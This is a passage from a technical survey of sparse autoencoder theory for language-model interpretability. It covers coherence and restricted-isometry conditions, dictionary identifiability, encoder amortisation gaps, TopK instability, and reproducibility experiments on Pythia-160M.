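Later estimators use more information about the errors. Random measurement error inflates the matrix of inner products D̃ᵀD̃, and if we know the error's covariance we can subtract the expected excess. The CoCoLasso does this and keeps the problem convex. *Improved Matrix Uncertainty Selector* (2011) uses estimates of the error variances to refine the original MU-selector. *Rank-Based Sparse Regression in Principal Components Space under Measurement Error* (2026) is a more recent example of work on the problem. Tesso and Nguefack-Tsague compared several corrections on simulated and genetic data and concluded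 that the best choice depends on the problem. They also note that many researchers skip the correction because they lack the information it requires.

That difficulty is worse for SAEs because nobody has a language model's true dictionary to compare with, whereas laboratories can repeat a measurement to estimate its error. The errors may also be systematic. If one learned atom stands for two true features, no small bound on the error in individual entries will describe the mistake.

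### Checking the conditions at the scale of a sparse autoencoder

The classical guarantee for basis pursuit uses only the mutual coherence μ. Suppose Dh = 0. Taking the inner product with atom i shows that |hᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the other entries' absolute values, so

|hᵢ| ≤ μ‖h‖₁/(1 + μ)

Any k entries together therefore hold less than half of ‖h‖₁ if

k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

and the null space property follows. This condition is easy to check, but there is a limit to how small μ can be when a dictionary has p atoms in n dimensions. The matrix DᵀD has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to p. At most n of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least p²/n. The sum of squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of all squared cosines, which is at most p + p(p − 1)μ². Combining the two gives the Welch bound:

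μ ≥ √((p − n)/(n(p − 1)))

A dictionary of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.0325 (the Welch bound), so the condition covers at most 15 active atoms. Researchers run SAEs of this size with 40 active atoms. To cover 40, the activations would need almost 2,500 dimensions. Even 15 is very optimistic, because a dictionary reaches the Welch bound only if all pairs of atoms have the same absolute cosine. A random dictionary of this size has a coherence of about 0.19, which lowers the limit to three active atoms, and a single pair of atoms with a cosine of 0.5 lowers it to one.

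Guarantees based on coherence are pessimistic because they treat all overlaps between atoms as adding up in the worst way. In a real set of atoms, many overlaps have opposite signs and partly cancel, which the RIP takes into account. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that coherence-based proofs only cover up to order √n active features, while suitable random matrices can satisfy the RIP when n is a constant times k log(p/k). For k = 40 and p = 4,096, k log(p/k) is about 185, so 768 dimensions are enough if the constant is below about 4.

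Random atoms in 768 dimensions do not meet Candès's threshold for 40-atom codes, which requires a restricted isometry constant below 0.414. For a typical set of 80 such atoms, ‖Dz‖² ranges from about 0.46 to 1.75 for codes of length 1, so the constant is at least about 0.75. A constant below 1 would still rule out two different 40-atom codes for the same input, which is how Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the RIP for a known dictionary, but it would not give Candès's bound on the effect of dictionary error.

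Basis pursuit may still work well at this size. Herman and Strohmer's simulations used ten active atoms in 128 dimensions, or about 8% of the dimension. Forty active atoms in 768 dimensions is a smaller share, about 5%, and the number of atoms per dimension is similar. If SAE dictionaries behaved like random ones with random errors, we could expect the relative error in the code to be about the same as in the dictionary. But nothing in training makes the directions random, and features with related meanings may have similar atoms.

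Checking the RIP directly is infeasible because there are more than 10¹⁶⁹ sets of 80 atoms. Herman and Strohmer call checking these constants "still quite elusive", and the matrices for which they cite proofs are all random or randomly sampled. Testing a sample of sets would give evidence about typical inputs but could easily miss the worst set. Disproving Candès's condition is much easier, since one pair of atoms with a cosine above 0.414 is enough.

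Another approach does not require the method to work for every possible support. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) gives an efficient method that makes no assumption about the matrix but assumes that the support is chosen uniformly at random. Features in text do not occur this way. The guarantee is also for prediction error, which corresponds to reconstruction quality rather than the accuracy of the code.

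## Whether a dictionary can be learned accurately enough

The guarantees for sparse codes hold only when the dictionary error is small. At λ = 0.2, for example, Mehta and Gray's permissible radius is below 0.00019 for every input. For training to get that close, the data must determine the dictionary, the training objective must have a minimum near that dictionary, and an algorithm must find that minimum. The known proofs assume that a true dictionary exists and that the inputs are sparse combinations of its atoms. Let m be the number of atoms, d the number of dimensions and k the number of atoms active at once.

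### When the data determine the dictionary

Suppose every input combines at most k atoms of the true dictionary, plus noise of length at most η, and another dictionary of m atoms also reconstructs every input to within η using at most k atoms. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves that the two dictionaries must then agree up to the order and scale of their atoms, with an error proportional to η. The codes agree in the same sense.

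The theorem needs the spark condition, which means that no two different codes with at most k atoms produce the same input. It also needs enough varied data. A sufficient number of inputs is

m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k atoms out of m. To see where this comes from, arrange the atoms in a circle and consider the m runs of k neighbouring atoms. For each run, collect (k − 1)·C(m, k) + 1 inputs that use only its atoms, such that any k of these inputs are linearly independent. The other dictionary has only C(m, k) possible supports, so at least k of the inputs must share one. Those k inputs span the whole subspace of the run, so the atoms in the shared support must span nearly the same subspace. Each true atom is the only one that belongs to all the runs containing it, so intersecting the matching subspaces isolates its direction.

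With m = 10 and k = 2, there are 45 possible pairs, and each of the ten runs needs 46 inputs, for a total of 460. With m = 4,096 and k = 40, the formula gives more than 10¹⁰¹. The number is so large because the argument covers the worst-case assignment of inputs to supports. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small cases, a small fraction of the formula's number was almost always enough. It is still not known how many inputs are necessary.

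Other requirements are milder than in earlier theorems, which needed data from every combination of k atoms. Here m combinations are enough, and sometimes far fewer. For example, if 1,600 atoms are arranged in a 40 by 40 grid, the 80 combinations formed by the rows and columns are enough, because each atom is the only one shared by its row and its column.

The spark condition need not hold in full either. Garfinkle and Hillar give an example with five orthonormal atoms and a sixth equal to d₁ + d₃ + d₅. Data from the six neighbouring pairs of atoms still determine this dictionary, but two-atom codes are not unique, because d₁ + d₃ and d₆ − d₅ are the same input. Knowing every atom is therefore not always enough to tell which atoms produced an input.

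The true number of atoms, m, is usually unknown. If the noise is small enough, no dictionary with fewer than m atoms can reconstruct the data this well. A larger dictionary can, but then the theorem guarantees fewer of the true atoms. With the circular arrangement, m = 4,096 and k = 40, the theorem guarantees 4,057 true atoms if the dictionary has one surplus atom, and none if it has 106. With the grid arrangement, each surplus atom reduces the guaranteed number by only one.

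An error proportional to the noise can still be too large for the Lasso encoder. In the simplest case, where each input contains one feature of strength at least c, the bound on each atom's error is 2η/c for noise of size η. Kumagai's version of the permissible radius, which uses the largest single-atom error, is at most λ³/64, or 0.000125 at λ = 0.2. For features of strength 1, the noise would have to be below about 0.00006 for the bound to fall within that radius. If noise makes up 10% of an activation's squared length, as in the earlier example, the bound is 0.63. The constant multiplying the noise is bigger for larger k, and there is no known efficient way to compute it in general.

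### A local minimum near the true dictionary

Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem applies to any dictionary that fits the data well enough, but it gives no method for finding one. In practice, people minimise an objective such as the average Lasso cost. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, prove that this objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary if:

- each input uses k atoms chosen uniformly at random, and the non-zero coefficients have uncorrelated random signs and exceed some minimum size;
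- for any k atoms, their absolute cosines with any other atom add up to at most ¼;
- λ is at most a quarter of the minimum coefficient, and the noise is small compared with λ;
- k is small compared with m, and the atoms overlap little enough overall, in a sense that depends on how the coefficients vary.

With unlimited data, the guaranteed distance from the true dictionary can be any value slightly above

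24κ²(‖D‖ + 1)·(k/m)·‖DᵀD − I‖·λ/a

Here a is the average size of a non-zero coefficient, and κ is at most 1, which it reaches when all coefficients are equally large. ‖D‖ is the operator norm of D. ‖DᵀD − I‖ is a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, so it measures the total overlap between atoms. The distance between dictionaries also uses the Frobenius norm and is never smaller than the dictionary error ε.

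The proof compares the objective at the true dictionary with its values on a sphere of radius r around it. Moving the atoms by r worsens the fit by an amount of order r². When atoms overlap, the same move can lower the L1 penalty, but only by an amount of order λr. Beyond a radius proportional to λ, the worse fit outweighs the lower penalty. The objective is then higher everywhere on the sphere than at its centre, so there must be a local minimum inside.

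If the atoms are orthonormal, they have no overlap and the local minimum lies exactly at the true dictionary. If they overlap, reducing λ guarantees a local minimum closer to the true dictionary, and arbitrarily close when there is no noise. With noise, λ cannot go below a multiple of the noise level, so the guaranteed bound on the distance cannot shrink below a certain value, even with more data.

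This makes it hard to reach the permissible radius. The guaranteed distance is proportional to λ, whereas the largest possible radius is proportional to λ³. If a user learns the dictionary and computes the codes with the same λ, halving λ halves the guaranteed distance but divides the largest possible radius by eight. Learning the dictionary with a much smaller λ than the one used for coding helps, but the noise limits how small that λ can be.

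Without noise, the number of inputs must be of order d·m³. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, that is about 5 × 10¹³, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. Noise generally multiplies the number by a further 1/r².

The theorem also allows outliers, which are training inputs unrelated to the dictionary. Their total squared length, divided by the number of ordinary inputs, can be at most about r²/(4m) times the average squared length of a code. For r = 0.1 and m = 4,096, this allows roughly one outlier of ordinary size per 1.6 million inputs. Gribonval and colleagues prove another condition that does not become stricter as r shrinks, provided the atoms span the whole space.

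The conditions exclude dictionaries of the size used for neural networks. The overlap condition requires a quantity that never exceeds 1 to be larger than a second quantity that grows with the overlap. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the second quantity is at least 9 with one atom active at a time and at least 360 with 40. Even two orthonormal bases with the least possible overlap would need more than 21,000 dimensions to meet the condition with one active atom. Gribonval and colleagues think the limit on how overcomplete the dictionary can be probably comes from their use of coherence in the proof.

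A local result also leaves out what happens elsewhere. A training run that starts far away may still settle at a different minimum.

### Algorithms with recovery proofs

Some algorithms provably reach the true dictionary. Gribonval and colleagues list several, including one by Agarwal and colleagues that clusters the inputs to find rough atoms, then alternates between computing codes and updating the atoms. It recovers the dictionary exactly from on the order of m² log m noiseless inputs. But the number of active atoms per input can grow no faster than d^(1/9), which is about 2 for d = 768.

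*Simple, efficient, and neural algorithms for sparse coding* (Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra, 2015) allows more active atoms. As Kumagai states its result, the number of active atoms k can be of order √d/log d, and the number of atoms m can be any fixed multiple of the dimension d. Given enough data, the largest atom error is below any chosen power of 1/d with high probability. If λ shrinks like d^(−1/4), Kumagai's permissible radius shrinks like d^(−3/4), so the algorithm's error falls within that radius when d is large enough.

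In theory, then, a dictionary can be learned accurately enough if the data follow the sparse model. But the result is asymptotic and gives no minimum size for d or the data set. For d = 768, √d/log d is about 4, before multiplying by an unknown constant.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove recovery for a simplified SAE trained by gradient descent. Each atom w has length 1 and serves as both encoder and decoder, with a fixed negative offset b. The output is scaled down so far that the reconstruction is negligible and the atoms do not affect one another. One training step is

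w ← w + step size × Σ φ(wᵀx)·x, rescaled to length 1

where the sum runs over the inputs, and φ gives a large weight only to inputs that match w well. With many random starting points, some atom will by chance begin a little closer to a given feature v than to the others. The inputs that match it best then contain v unusually often. Adding them up moves the atom towards v, while the other features in those inputs vary and largely average out. The next step starts from a better match, and so the effect grows.

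Chen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every true feature gets an atom within a fixed number of steps, and that the cosine between the feature and its atom approaches 1 as the number of features grows. They assume that the features have random Gaussian directions, occur about equally often and have large enough coefficients, and that each input contains only a fixed number of features, s.

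The theorem also requires a very wide SAE. If all active coefficients are equal, it needs at least about m^(1 + s/2) atoms, to leading order, for m true features with s active at a time. For 256 features with three active at a time, this is about a million atoms. In simulations where the atoms did interact, far fewer were enough. Once one atom has learned a feature, the reconstruction accounts for it, and the remaining error no longer pulls other atoms towards the same feature.

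The condition on co-occurrence is harder to avoid. Among the inputs that contain one feature, the share that also contains any particular other feature must be well below 1/√m, where m is the number of features. In an experiment with 256 features in 48 dimensions and 2,048 atoms, the proportion of features recovered fell sharply as this share approached 1/√256, or about 6%. For 4,096 features the limit is 1.6%, so a feature that appears in 2% of inputs, independently of the rest, would exceed it.

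In that experiment, Chen and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine of at least 0.946 with it. Two unit vectors with this cosine are 0.33 apart, more than 2,000 times the largest radius Kumagai's theorem allows at λ = 0.2. Many recovered atoms may have been closer, but meeting the threshold does not guarantee that a dictionary is within the permissible radius. The theorem also can't establish whether an SAE of a particular size is accurate enough, because it gives no numerical error for that size.

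### What a well-trained sparse autoencoder recovers

Other theorems describe the best possible SAE without modeling how it is trained. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features are the unique optimum, apart from reordering and unused atoms, when the SAE is wide enough and the features are so sparse that almost no input contains more than one. Real activations are unlikely to be that sparse, since researchers commonly use dozens of active atoms per token to reconstruct them.

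A low reconstruction loss alone is not evidence of recovery. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that an SAE with more atoms than features can reach near-zero loss without learning any true feature. For example, take two features along the axes of a plane and three atoms:

a₁ = (0.71, 0.71), a₂ = (0.71, −0.71), a₃ = (−0.71, 0.71)

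Suppose the encoder takes the inner product of the input with each atom and replaces negative scores with zero. The input (1, 0) then has the code (0.71, 0.71, 0), and (0, 1) has the code (0.71, 0, 0.71). Both reconstructions are exact apart from rounding, but no atom points along a feature.

This is compatible with Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem, which limits each code to the true number of active atoms. The false dictionary exceeds that limit because it uses two atoms for inputs that need only one. A TopK SAE also limits the number of active atoms, but the user chooses the limit without knowing the true number. If the limit is too high, false dictionaries like this one may fit the data perfectly.

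Training can also stop at a dictionary that fits poorly. Tang and colleagues describe an SAE with two atoms for two perpendicular features, where only one atom may be active at a time. One atom activates for both features and outputs (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them, while the other never activates. The gradient is zero at this point, so gradient descent stays there even though a perfect solution exists.

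A real model may have many more features than its SAE has atoms. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove that an undersized dictionary can still recover the most common features. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all features except the m most common. A dictionary of m atoms recovers feature i if

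pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

for a constant C that does not depend on m or on the number of true features. "Recovers" means reaching a cosine above some chosen value below 1, and C depends on that value.

If the frequency of the i-th most common feature falls like i^(−α), with α > 1, the number of features that a dictionary of m atoms is guaranteed to recover is of order m^(1 − 1/α). Ignoring the constant factor, a dictionary of 131,072 atoms is guaranteed to recover 362 features for α = 2 and about 3 for α = 1.1. SAEs in Peng and colleagues' simulations recovered a much larger fraction of the features than this guarantee implies.

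The theorem assumes that the dictionary's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, which training may not achieve. The user must also choose the right number of active atoms. In addition, any two features must sometimes occur without each other, and this fails for hierarchies. Suppose that a feature for jazz only ever occurs together with one for music. For any number c ≥ 0,

z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = (z₁ + cz₂)d₁ + z₂(d₂ − cd₁)

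where d₁ is the music atom and d₂ the jazz atom. The code on the right has the same support as the one on the left and reconstructs the input equally well. The data therefore cannot tell us how much of the music direction to subtract from the jazz atom. Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary still recovers when common features of this kind are active. But the distance to the true atoms need not be small, so there may be no way to get the dictionary within the permissible radius.

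Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the atoms in SAEs of size 4,096 had a match in each of five larger SAEs, up to size 131,072. This agrees with the prediction that common features persist as SAEs grow. However, a cosine of 0.7 was enough for a match, and two unit vectors with that cosine are 0.77 apart. Such tests can support the claim that SAEs share features, but they don't show that any SAE has learned those features accurately. A theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also compares trained SAEs with each other rather than with a true dictionary.

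### From dictionary error to prediction error

Some users need the codes only as inputs to a predictor. Kumagai studied self-taught learning, which learns a dictionary from unlabelled inputs and then trains a linear predictor on the codes of labelled ones. The two sets may come from different sources, such as general photographs and medical images. His theorem bounds how much error in the dictionary harms the predictor.

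The theorem uses two definitions. An encoder is locally stable if every input has a permissible radius such that, when the dictionary error is within that radius, the input's code changes by at most a constant L times the error. A dictionary is transfer learnable if, with high probability, an algorithm can learn it from the unlabelled data to within the smallest permissible radius among the labelled inputs. A single labelled input with a tiny encoder margin can therefore make the requirement very strict.

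Let ε now be the largest single-atom error. The excess risk is the predictor's expected loss on new data, minus that of the best linear predictor on codes from the true dictionary. With high probability, it is at most

A/√n + Bε + C·n^(1/4)·√ε

where A, B and C depend on L, the lengths of the codes, the size of the predictor's weights and the loss function. The theorem and its proof give slightly different values for B, but this does not affect how the bound depends on ε.

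The term A/√n is the usual error from limited labelled data, and it would remain even with a perfect dictionary. The term Bε comes from giving a fixed predictor slightly wrong codes.

The remaining term arises because the predictor also trains on the wrong codes and so learns different weights. Its training objective includes a penalty on large weights, scaled by ρ. The wrong codes change this objective by an amount of order ε, which can move the best weights by an amount of order √(ε/ρ). Kumagai lets ρ shrink like 1/√n, because more labelled data need less regularisation, so 1/√ρ grows like n^(1/4).

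For a fixed dictionary error, this last term grows as labelled data accumulate. It stays within the order of 1/√n only if ε is at most about n^(−3/2). If ε shrinks like 1/√N, a common rate in statistics, then N must be at least about n³. If N grows only in proportion to n, the term does not shrink.

Kumagai and Kanamori (2019), in *Risk bound of transfer learning using parametric feature mapping*, proved a revised bound. They choose ρ according to both n and the dictionary error, and no longer assume a fixed limit on the weights. The excess risk is then at most of order

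max(n^(−1/2), ε^(2/7))

This bound does not get worse with more labelled data, but it requires an even more accurate dictionary. If the dictionary is learned at the same rate, N must be at least about n^(7/2) before the labelled data become the limiting factor. The table gives the required sizes, omitting constants.

| Labelled inputs n | Largest ε, original bound | Unlabelled inputs N, original bound | Unlabelled inputs N, revised bound |
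|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 10⁶ | 10⁷ |
| 1,000 | 0.00003 | 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 10¹² | 10¹⁴ |

With fewer unlabelled inputs than the last column lists, the revised bound is of order N^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many unlabelled inputs, and adding labels does not lower it. These are upper bounds, so a real predictor may need much less data.

Both bounds also require the dictionary to be within the permissible radius. At a rate of exactly 1/√N, getting within the radius of 0.00004 calculated earlier for d = 512 would take about 600 million unlabelled inputs. The revised bound also requires the average of 1/radius over inputs to be finite. For the Lasso encoder, the guaranteed radius is proportional to the square of the margin, so this average is infinite if margins close to zero are about as common as slightly larger ones.

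When the conditions hold, a predictor trained on the learned codes will do nearly as well, on average, as the best linear predictor that uses the true dictionary. Both predictors may still do poorly if the true dictionary of the unlabelled data has little to do with the labelled task.

Good predictions do not show that individual features are correct. As with reconstruction, rotating the codes and adjusting the weights to match leaves every prediction the same, but each new coefficient may mix many of the old ones. Also, if an atom is active on only one input in a million, a completely wrong coefficient for it hardly affects the average loss but could mislead someone studying that input. Kumagai's theorem assumes accurate atoms to guarantee good predictions, so we cannot use it to infer accurate atoms from good predictions, and even an exact atom may mean nothing to a human reader.

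## Why sparse autoencoders can share a dictionary and still disagree on codes

Mehta and Gray's theorems work because a Lasso code solves an optimisation problem. Except in rare ties, the dictionary, the input and λ determine the code, so we can compare two codes by comparing the problems they solve. An SAE's code comes from an encoder with its own weights, not from solving such a problem, and two SAEs with identical dictionaries can have different encoders.

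For ReLU encoders there is a simpler bound. Replacing negative scores with zero never moves two vectors further apart. If the encoders have weights W and W̃ and offsets b and b̃ (including the learned centre), their codes for an input x differ by at most

‖(W̃ − W)x + b̃ − b‖

This bound needs no margin and no condition on the atoms, but it is useful only if the encoders are close. Training does not force two SAEs with similar dictionaries to have similar encoders. The bound does not hold for TopK encoders, because their codes can change discontinuously.

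### Learned iterative encoders

In the earlier three-atom example, the one-pass ReLU encoder activated two extra atoms because they overlapped with the correct one. An optimiser leaves such atoms out because the correct atom already accounts for the input. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, call this effect explaining away and designed a fast encoder that approximates it.

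ISTA, the basic iterative solver for the Lasso, produces this effect by starting from z = 0 and repeating

z ← h(Wx + Sz), with W = Dᵀ/L and S = I − DᵀD/L

Here h is soft thresholding at λ/L, and L is at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. The entry of S for two different atoms is minus their cosine similarity divided by L, so an active atom lowers the scores of atoms that resemble it.

We can see this with the three-atom dictionary (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), using x = (1.2, 1.6), λ = 0.5 and L = 2. The first step gives the code (0.35, 0.55, 0.75), with all three atoms active. The coefficient of d₃ then grows while the other two shrink. The coefficient of d₁ reaches zero at the 12th step and that of d₂ at the 16th, and the code then approaches the Lasso code, (0, 0, 1.5).

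Gregor and LeCun proposed running only a few steps, but learning W, S and the thresholds instead of calculating them from D. They trained this encoder, called LISTA, on image patches paired with their exact Lasso codes. The encoder only has to work for inputs like those in training. The table shows the squared distance from the exact code for patches of 10 by 10 pixels.

| Encoder | 100 atoms | 400 atoms |
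|---|---|---|
| One pass with soft thresholding | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| LISTA, 1 step | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| LISTA, 3 steps | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| LISTA, 7 steps | 0.52 | 1.62 |

The faster solver FISTA needed 18 steps to match one step of LISTA when the dictionary had 100 atoms, and 35 steps when it had 400. However, all encoders did worse on the overcomplete dictionary, and LISTA is not guaranteed to reach the exact code if it runs for more steps than it was trained for.

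### The amortisation gap

The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes an encoder produces and the best sparse codes. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, it is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough to represent the optimal codes and training finds them. O'Neill and colleagues prove that the standard SAE encoder is not expressive enough.

The proof compares the ranks of two matrices. Suppose there are n features in d dimensions, with d smaller than n, and a ReLU encoder without offsets recovers every combination of up to two features exactly. When each feature is presented alone at strength 1, the encoder's scores before the ReLU form an n by n matrix with one row per feature. Its diagonal entries must be 1, and the others must be zero or negative so that the ReLU sets them to zero.

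When features i and j are present together, the score for feature i is 1 plus its entry in row j, because scores are linear. This sum must equal 1, so the entry must be zero. Repeating the argument for every pair shows that the table is the identity matrix, which has rank n. But every score is a linear function of only d numbers, so the rank cannot exceed d, which is a contradiction.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every sparse code, so an encoder could still recover most codes that occur in practice, with small errors. The proof also doesn't apply to encoders like LISTA, in which each step can correct errors from the previous one.

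O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. They scored each method by the correlation between true and estimated coefficients, after matching the features. When they trained encoders directly on the true codes, a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder. When they supplied the true dictionary instead, optimising each code separately worked best. The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions.

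O'Neill and colleagues also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2 activations. The automated interpretability score was about 0.6 for both the SAE and an iterative sparse coding method, but 0.83 for an SAE with a hidden layer in its encoder. A more powerful encoder can therefore give more interpretable atoms, although the iterative method did not help here. They suspect they had not tuned it well enough.

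A poor encoder is only part of the problem. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found that solving for each code separately hardly helped when the SAE's dictionary was wrong. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two findings. It points out that training updates the dictionary using the inferred codes, so bad codes lead to bad atoms, which in turn limit the codes. Replacing the encoder after training doesn't repair the atoms.

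Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used iterative inference throughout training, on activations from Gemma-2-2B and with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms. Classifiers trained on the resulting codes averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations. The gain over the SAE was small but consistent across all eight.

The gap comes partly from choosing the wrong atoms and partly from giving the right atoms the wrong coefficients. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a trained encoder with a form of matching pursuit, which picks atoms and then fits their coefficients by least squares. In an SAE with a sparsely connected dictionary, the two methods' supports overlapped by about 82%. Refitting the coefficients reduced the relative reconstruction error by 0.024.

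A one-pass encoder can also be more stable than the solver it approximates. For example, suppose λ = 0.1 and two atoms lie 0.01 radians on either side of the input (1, 0). Moving the input by 0.01 onto the second atom changes the Lasso code from about (0.45, 0.45) to (0, 0.9), so the code moves about 64 times as far as the input. A ReLU encoder could reproduce this change only if its weights stretched some vectors by at least that factor. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that gradient descent keeps the weights too small to reproduce such steep changes. It proposes adding a squared penalty, as in the elastic net, so that the target codes change more gradually.

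### Jumps at the TopK cut-off

TopK encoders are also unstable when scores are nearly tied at the cutoff. Suppose k = 1 and two atoms have scores of 0.500 and 0.499. The code is (0.500, 0). If the second score rises by 0.002, the code becomes (0, 0.501), so it moves by about 0.71, roughly 350 times as far as the scores. With soft thresholding at 0.25, the same change moves the code from (0.250, 0.249) to (0.250, 0.251), a distance of only 0.002.

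The Lasso can also replace one atom with another, but the new atom's coefficient starts from zero. With TopK, it starts at the cut-off, which is the k-th largest score. A TopK code is stable only if there is a clear gap between the k-th and (k + 1)-th scores. If that gap is more than 2t and no score changes by more than t, the same atoms stay active. In the example, this holds when every score changes by less than 0.0005.

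Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often such swaps happen in publicly available SAEs for small Pythia models. Li set one active coefficient to zero at one layer and recomputed the code at the next. This changed which of the next layer's atoms were active in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of SAEs. Reducing the coefficient by only 10% changed the selection in 19% to 25% of cases.

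When the selection changed, the atoms that entered or left accounted for 73% to 84% of the squared change in the code. Their coefficients typically changed about six to ten times as much as their scores. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, atoms often crossed zero too, but they accounted for only 5% of the squared change.

These jumps can make a change in the model look larger than it was. Li multiplied the coefficient changes of the entering and leaving atoms by their directions, and the result was 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the actual change in the activation at the median. A change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancelled the excess. Someone who reads only the codes would miss this and overestimate the effect of the intervention.

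### Two accurate encoders for one dictionary

The dictionary may not determine the code, even if the encoder has unlimited computing power. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello ask when two training runs must produce nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign. Such agreement is a weaker requirement than finding the true features, because two runs can agree on the same wrong answer, but researchers can measure it without knowing the true features.

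Their Theorem 3.2 shows that some dictionaries always allow two equally accurate encoders with different supports. For k = 2, the construction includes these four atoms:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.89, 0.45), d₄ = (0.45, 0.89)

The input (1, 1) equals d₁ + d₂, and it also equals about 0.745d₃ + 0.745d₄. Both codes use two atoms and reconstruct the input exactly, but they share no atoms. Either pair can also reconstruct any other point in the plane if coefficients may be negative. For (1, 1), the Lasso objective is lower with d₃ and d₄ because their coefficients have a smaller sum. The loss of a TopK SAE is the same for both codes, since it depends only on the reconstruction once k is fixed.

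For larger k, only one pair of active atoms changes and the other k − 2 stay the same. Given any continuous encoder for such a dictionary, Nelson and colleagues construct another that reconstructs every input equally accurately. The two encoders produce different supports for some inputs, as long as the reconstructions make some use of the plane containing the interchangeable pairs.

The theorem shows that this can happen, but not that it happens in trained SAEs. In the proof, all atoms lie in a k-dimensional space, so with k = 40 the dictionary could reconstruct only 40 of the 768 dimensions of a Pythia-160M activation. The proof also allows the second encoder to be any continuous function, including one that a linear map followed by TopK cannot represent.

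### Conditions for reproducible codes

Nelson and colleagues use a weaker form of the restricted isometry property (RIP) to rule out interchangeable supports. The usual property applies to every set of 2k atoms, which is too many sets to check. Approximate RIP applies only to sets formed by combining the supports of two inputs in the data. It requires D to nearly preserve the length of every code on each such set, with constant δ.

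Their Theorem 3.6 considers two SAEs with k active atoms and bounded inputs. Its main assumptions are:

- **Approximate RIP:** both dictionaries satisfy it with δ below 1.
- **Richness:** for every atom, some pair of observed supports has that atom and no other in common. Any two atoms also appear in some pair of supports that do not overlap.
- **Diversity:** inputs with the same support have coefficients that vary enough to fill a k-dimensional region.
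- **Accuracy:** both SAEs reconstruct every input with an error of at most ε, and ε is below a certain ceiling.

A single matching of the atoms' order and signs then makes both the dictionaries and the codes nearly equal. The bounds on the remaining differences shrink to zero as ε does, if the data, k and δ stay fixed.

The proof resembles Garfinkle and Hillar's. It matches the subspaces spanned by the supports of the two SAEs, using k varied inputs for each, and then intersects those subspaces to match single atoms. Approximate RIP then bounds the difference between the codes.

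The richness assumption excludes hierarchies such as the earlier example of jazz and music. Every support that contains jazz also contains music, so no two supports have only jazz in common.

The original proof had a gap because its diversity assumption was too weak. Nelson and colleagues noticed this after the paper's acceptance, while formalising the argument in the proof checker Lean with help from GPT-6 Astra. The proof needs the k varied inputs to share a support in both SAEs, so they repaired it by strengthening the assumption. Lean verified the final bounds. They proved on paper, but did not check in Lean, that the new assumption guarantees the required inputs.

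### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues made three changes to a TopK SAE, each aimed at one obstacle to reproducible codes.

The first change was to allow negative coefficients. A standard TopK SAE needs two opposite atoms, d and −d, to represent a direction that can vary both ways. This uses up atoms and gives the dictionary the highest possible coherence. The new rule keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs.

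Second, they added a penalty for poorly conditioned sets of atoms. For a set S of atoms, let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of D_SᵀD_S. These eigenvalues all equal 1 if the atoms are orthonormal, and the penalty is the average of (λᵢ − 1)². To avoid comparing pairs of inputs, they compute the penalty during training on the 2k atoms with the largest absolute scores for one input, which are the most likely candidates for that input's code.

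Third, they replaced the one-pass encoder with five steps of a LISTA-style encoder:

z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

AbsTopK is the signed selection rule, b is the learned centre, and training learns the matrix S as well as W.

The penalty only indirectly measures whether approximate RIP holds, because it averages over eigenvalues while δ depends on the most extreme one. On Pythia-160M, the penalty reduced the measured average from 0.183 to 0.114. Sets of 80 random atoms would give about 79/768, or 0.103, so the learned atoms were almost as well spread as random ones on this measure. But an average of 0.114 over 80 eigenvalues is compatible with any δ from 0.34 to about 3, so it doesn't confirm that δ is below 1.

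### Agreement on synthetic data

For the synthetic tests, Nelson and colleagues drew 4,096 random unit vectors in 768 dimensions as the true dictionary. They generated Gaussian coefficients and kept the largest in absolute value, without adding noise. They then trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and matched atoms between each pair of SAEs to maximize the total absolute cosine similarity.

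To compare supports, they computed the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of atoms active in both codes divided by the number active in at least one. They also replaced each SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which repeatedly adds the atom most correlated with the residual and refits all the coefficients. This reference solver is greedy and may miss the best code, but it helps separate encoder problems from dictionary problems.

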